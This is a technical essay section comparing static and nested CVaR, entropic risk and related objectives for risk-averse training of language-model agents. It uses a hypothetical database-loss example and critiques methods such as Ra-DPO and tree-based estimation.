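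The difference comes from how much weight each measure can put on an outcome. Static CVaR counts an episode at most $1/\alpha$ times as heavily as the mean does. Nested CVaR can apply that factor at every turn, so over $T$ turns the limit is $(1/\alpha)^T$. For ten turns at $\alpha=0.1$, the limit is ten billion, so nested CVaR can treat an episode with a probability of one in ten billion as certain.

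But nested CVaR can also be less harsh than static CVaR. It gives the gamble a value of 2, while static CVaR gives it 0.5. After a successful first turn, the static tail contains only the gamble's bad outcome, so static CVaR weights that outcome at three times its conditional probability. Nested CVaR at level 0.5 can weight it at no more than twice that probability.

A nested value also depends on when the randomness occurs. Suppose the reckless policy's 2% risk of data loss can arise in different ways.

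| How the agent loses data | Static CVaR at 0.05 | Nested CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One turn with a 2% chance of loss | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| A 20% chance of leaving the database in a fragile state, then a 10% chance of destroying it | −3.4 | −10 |
| Ten turns, each with a 0.2% chance of loss | −3.4 | −2.7 |

The operator's returns have the same distribution in all three rows, so the operator has no obvious reason to prefer the last way of losing a database to the second. A nested value therefore does not forecast anything the operator will observe, which is why Moghimi and Ku, among others, find nested measures difficult to interpret.

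Nested CVaR can also rate a worse policy as equal to a better one. Suppose the first turn fails with probability 0.6, and failure gives a return of 0. The CVaR at level 0.5 is then 0 at the start, whatever the agent does after a success. A policy that takes a reward of 1 after a success when it could have taken 3 is therefore still optimal at the start, though not at the second turn. Moghimi and Ku note that giving some weight to the mean removes such ties.

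Time consistency rules out only a reversal of preference that would happen whatever the agent observed. An agent using a nested measure can therefore prefer one plan at the start and another after a bad first turn. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, overstate the condition when they say it prevents an agent from changing its mind about which option is riskier when new information arrives. Their conclusion that nested measures don't suit agents that go on learning indefinitely rests on this overstatement.

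### Entropic risk is consistent without nesting

For entropic risk, the static and nested values are the same. Write $\rho_\beta(Z \mid \text{turn 1})$ for the entropic risk of the return once the first turn's outcome is known. Averaging in two stages gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\mid \text{turn 1}\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta\,\rho_\beta(Z\mid \text{turn 1})}\Big],$$

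and taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ turns this into the nested recursion. The table applies it to the first example. Each cell gives the value of taking 3, then the value of the gamble.

| Measure | At the start | After a good first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR at 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 4 |
| Nested CVaR at 0.5 | 1.5 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Entropic risk at $\beta=-1$ | 1.25 and 1.07 | 3 and 2.10 |
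| Entropic risk at $\beta=-0.1$ | 2.16 and 4.15 | 3 and 6.04 |

A cautious agent with $\beta=-1$ takes 3 at both points, while a nearly neutral one with $\beta=-0.1$ gambles at both. At $\beta=-1$, the reckless policy has an entropic value of −6.1 regardless of how the risk of data loss is spread over the turns.

Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that a risk measure must be entropic if it is time consistent, depends only on the distribution of the total return, and responds to every loss that has a positive probability. The mean and the worst possible outcome are included as limiting cases. Their theorem assumed an infinite horizon, but *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) proves that two periods are enough, so the restriction applies even to an agent with two turns.

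The worst-of-$k$ objective, which suits small groups in other respects, must therefore be inconsistent in some decision problems. Suppose an episode ends at once with a return of 10 half the time. Otherwise the agent chooses between a certain 3 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. At the start, the expected worst of two returns is 5.41 for gambling and 4.75 for taking 3, so planning to gamble is better. If the episode continues, the gamble scores only 2.44, so taking 3 is better.

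A drawback of entropic risk is that rewards already earned don't affect the agent's choices, because they add the same constant to the value of every option. An agent that has used up most of an acceptable loss behaves exactly like one that has lost nothing, but an operator with a fixed loss budget would want the first agent to be more careful.

### Carrying the threshold along

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to optimise static CVaR without contradictions. Once the threshold in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula is fixed, the objective is the average of a transformed return. To maximise that average, the agent needs one number in addition to the usual state: how much it still has to earn to reach the threshold, which is the original threshold minus the rewards so far.

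In the first example, the right threshold is 3. After a good first turn, the agent has received no reward and still needs 3. Taking 3 leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of $2/3$, so the agent takes the 3 as planned. If the first turn had given a reward of 2, the agent would need only 1 more, and even a lost gamble would be enough. With a fixed threshold, this is an ordinary problem of maximising a mean, so the best plan stays best at every turn. The trainer still has to find the right starting threshold.

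The same simplification also helps when a model's weights stay fixed. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) shows that, for a fixed threshold, steering a diffusion model towards a mixture of the mean and CVaR has the same structure as steering it towards the mean. Existing samplers need only modified value estimates once they are given the best threshold. Q♯, which guides a frozen language model with a learned return distribution, could plausibly use the same change, because that distribution is enough to compute the average of any function of the final score.

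A language model can usually infer the running return from the prefix, which records what has happened. But if a grader silently subtracts points for slow tool calls, the agent can't determine how far it is from the threshold unless the developer writes the running total into its context. A critic also needs the threshold as an input, because the value of a prefix depends on it.

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed another extension, which adds the current risk level to the state instead of the threshold. In the example, the tail at the start is the worst half of all episodes. It includes every episode with a failed first turn and a third of the others, so after a success the relevant level falls from 0.5 to 1/3. CVaR at 1/3 is 3 for taking 3 and 1 for the gamble, so the agent again keeps to its plan.

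This decomposition can be used to explain a known policy but not to find the best one. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that algorithms based on it can miss the optimal CVaR policy however finely they divide the risk levels, contrary to earlier claims. The decomposition does work for VaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same current level, 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so no single rule based on the state and current level can be right for all three. Moghimi and Ku therefore calculate the changing levels only after training, to explain what their policy does.

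A model that accepts a risk level as input, like the steerable model of Liu and colleagues, should therefore keep the level it received at the prompt. Replacing it with an updated level at each turn would discard information that the best action may depend on.

### Choosing the later measures to fit the policy

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that judging a policy at later turns requires a risk measure for those turns, and that time consistency depends on which measure the designer picks. Using the same CVaR at every turn is one of many options.

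They construct later measures that make almost any policy time consistent, provided no alternative beats it in every outcome. The construction compares each alternative with the chosen policy only on outcomes where the chosen policy does at least as well. In the first example, taking 3 beats the gamble when the gamble would return 1, so on that outcome the gamble scores −2 and taking 3 scores 0. Taking 3 is then the best choice at the second turn as well as at the start.

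But the same construction also justifies the gamble. On the outcome where the gamble returns 10, taking 3 scores −7 and the gamble scores 0. Both policies can pass the test, so it doesn't help an operator choose between them. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the given policy and on more than the distribution of returns, and they leave numerical methods to future work. Their result is still useful as a warning that calling a policy time consistent means little without specifying the later measures.

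### Token, turn or episode

Any nested measure needs a unit of time, and the smallest for a language model is the token. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this unit in Ra-DPO, the method presented in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. Ra-DPO extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, without rollouts or a separate reward model. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that earlier risk-averse methods such as RA-RLHF work only with whole responses and don't account for how a model writes them token by token.

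Ra-DPO adds a term to the DPO loss, which they call the sequential risk ratio:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t} \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

At each prefix of a recorded response, the logarithm measures how much less likely the trained model is than the reference model to produce token $z$. If $\Phi$ is the mean, the sum is the token-by-token KL divergence used in the earlier method TDPO. Ra-DPO replaces the mean with CVaR or entropic risk. The loss in its second version penalises this measure of drift from the reference model along the rejected response.

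The risk here is therefore drift from the reference model rather than a low return, and limiting drift can conflict with avoiding low returns. Suppose that at some prefix the reference model starts a dangerous delete command with probability 0.1, and training has reduced this to 0.01. The mean of the log-ratio is only 0.14, because the probabilities of the other tokens have hardly changed. The average over its highest tenth is 2.30, so a penalty on the tail discourages removing the dangerous command much more strongly than a penalty on the mean does.

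The nested part of the theory also has less effect than the title suggests. In the paper's first recursion, the value of a prefix is an average over next tokens, and the risk measure applies to what follows a given token. But appending a token to a prefix is deterministic, so the risk measure receives a constant and returns it unchanged. The final loss applies a risk measure to the choice of each next token separately and sums the results along recorded text, so risk doesn't compound as it does in the ten-turn example.

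Zhang, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on human preferences between assistant responses. Ra-DPO usually ranked the preferred response higher at least as often as TDPO did, with less drift. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, its second version won 55.7% of length-adjusted comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, while TDPO's best version won 53.0% and DPO won 44.7%. The judge was a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and its ratings aren't a reliable guide to quality because they place models this small above GPT-4 Turbo. None of these measures shows how bad the worst responses are.

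The token is a poor unit for measuring return risk. In a 1,000-token response, nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by up to 20 at every token. The result would also depend on how the tokeniser splits words, which is unrelated to harm. The turn is more defensible, because the environment's randomness enters at tool calls, where a person or a safety check could still intervene. If an operator reassesses the agent after each turn and may stop it, a turn-by-turn measure describes that situation. Even then, splitting one tool call into two can change the measure's value.

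The episode is a natural unit for an operator who receives the result and pays for the damage, but it isn't the only one, because losses also add up over many episodes. For 1,000 independent episodes of the reckless policy, the CVaR at 0.05 of the total is about 0.67 per episode, slightly below the careful policy's 0.70. For 10,000 episodes it is about 0.75, above the careful policy's. As the number of episodes grows, the CVaR per episode approaches the mean, because good and bad luck average out. An operator who can absorb lost databases as a running cost may accept the reckless policy on that basis. An operator whose customers each own a single database probably shouldn't, and the episode is the right unit in that case.

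### What a group supplies, and what nesting costs

Eight rollouts from one prompt are eight draws of the total return, which is the data a static measure needs, but they contain almost no information about nested risk. After the first turn, the rollouts usually have different prefixes, so each prefix has only one continuation, and the CVaR of a single sampled return is that return. Applying the nested recursion to the group therefore gives the static plug-in estimate, and someone training with it could wrongly believe the objective was nested.

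Entropic risk is the exception, because its static and time-consistent values are equal. RS-GRPO with a negative $\beta$ would target both, though its estimate from a small group still limits the penalty for a rare disaster.

For other measures, the direct solution is to sample several continuations from every prefix. With 8 branches at each of 5 turns, one prompt requires $8^5 = 32{,}768$ episodes, and a batch of 128 prompts requires about 4.2 million. Eight branches are also too few to estimate CVaR at 0.05, and using 64 at each turn would require more than a billion episodes per prompt.

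Even the full tree gives a biased estimate. Suppose the measure at each turn is the expected worst of eight, which eight rollouts can estimate without bias in a single-turn task. If the only reward comes at the end, taking the lowest of eight branches at every turn gives the lowest score among all 32,768 episodes. The true nested value instead averages over many possible sets of eight before each comparison. The reckless policy has a 2% risk of data loss, spread evenly over five turns. Its true nested value is −0.64, but the tree will almost certainly contain a data loss, which makes the estimate −10.

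A critic avoids both problems if its predictions are accurate. Ruszczyński and Zhang draw $N$ possible next states at each turn, look up the learned value of each, and combine the average of these values with the worst. Given correct values for the next states, this is an unbiased estimate of a nested measure built from the mean and the worst of $N$. With eight draws at each of five turns, it takes 40 one-turn samples per episode instead of a tree. Even a small $N$ makes the objective cautious, and the caution compounds slowly over turns. In the example of ten turns that each have a 0.1 chance of losing 1, the mean is −1, the static worst of two is −1.50, and the nested worst of two is −1.90.

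Their regret bound still grows quickly with the number of turns. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ episodes, and the bound is proportional to $N^{H-1}\sqrt{K}$, where $H$ is the number of stages. For $N=8$ and $H=5$, the first factor is 4,096, so keeping the bound on average regret at a given level takes about 17 million times as many episodes as it would without that factor. For $N=2$ and the same $H$, the multiple is 256. The number of episodes actually needed may be far lower, since these figures come from an upper bound. The experiments covered only an assignment problem and a short bandit problem, not language models.

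An agent's developer could also branch only at irreversible steps. If each episode has one such step, eight rollouts up to it with eight continuations each give 64 episodes per prompt. This requires a snapshot of the environment and a way to recognise the step in advance. The method would miss a loss that begins with an action nobody thought was dangerous.
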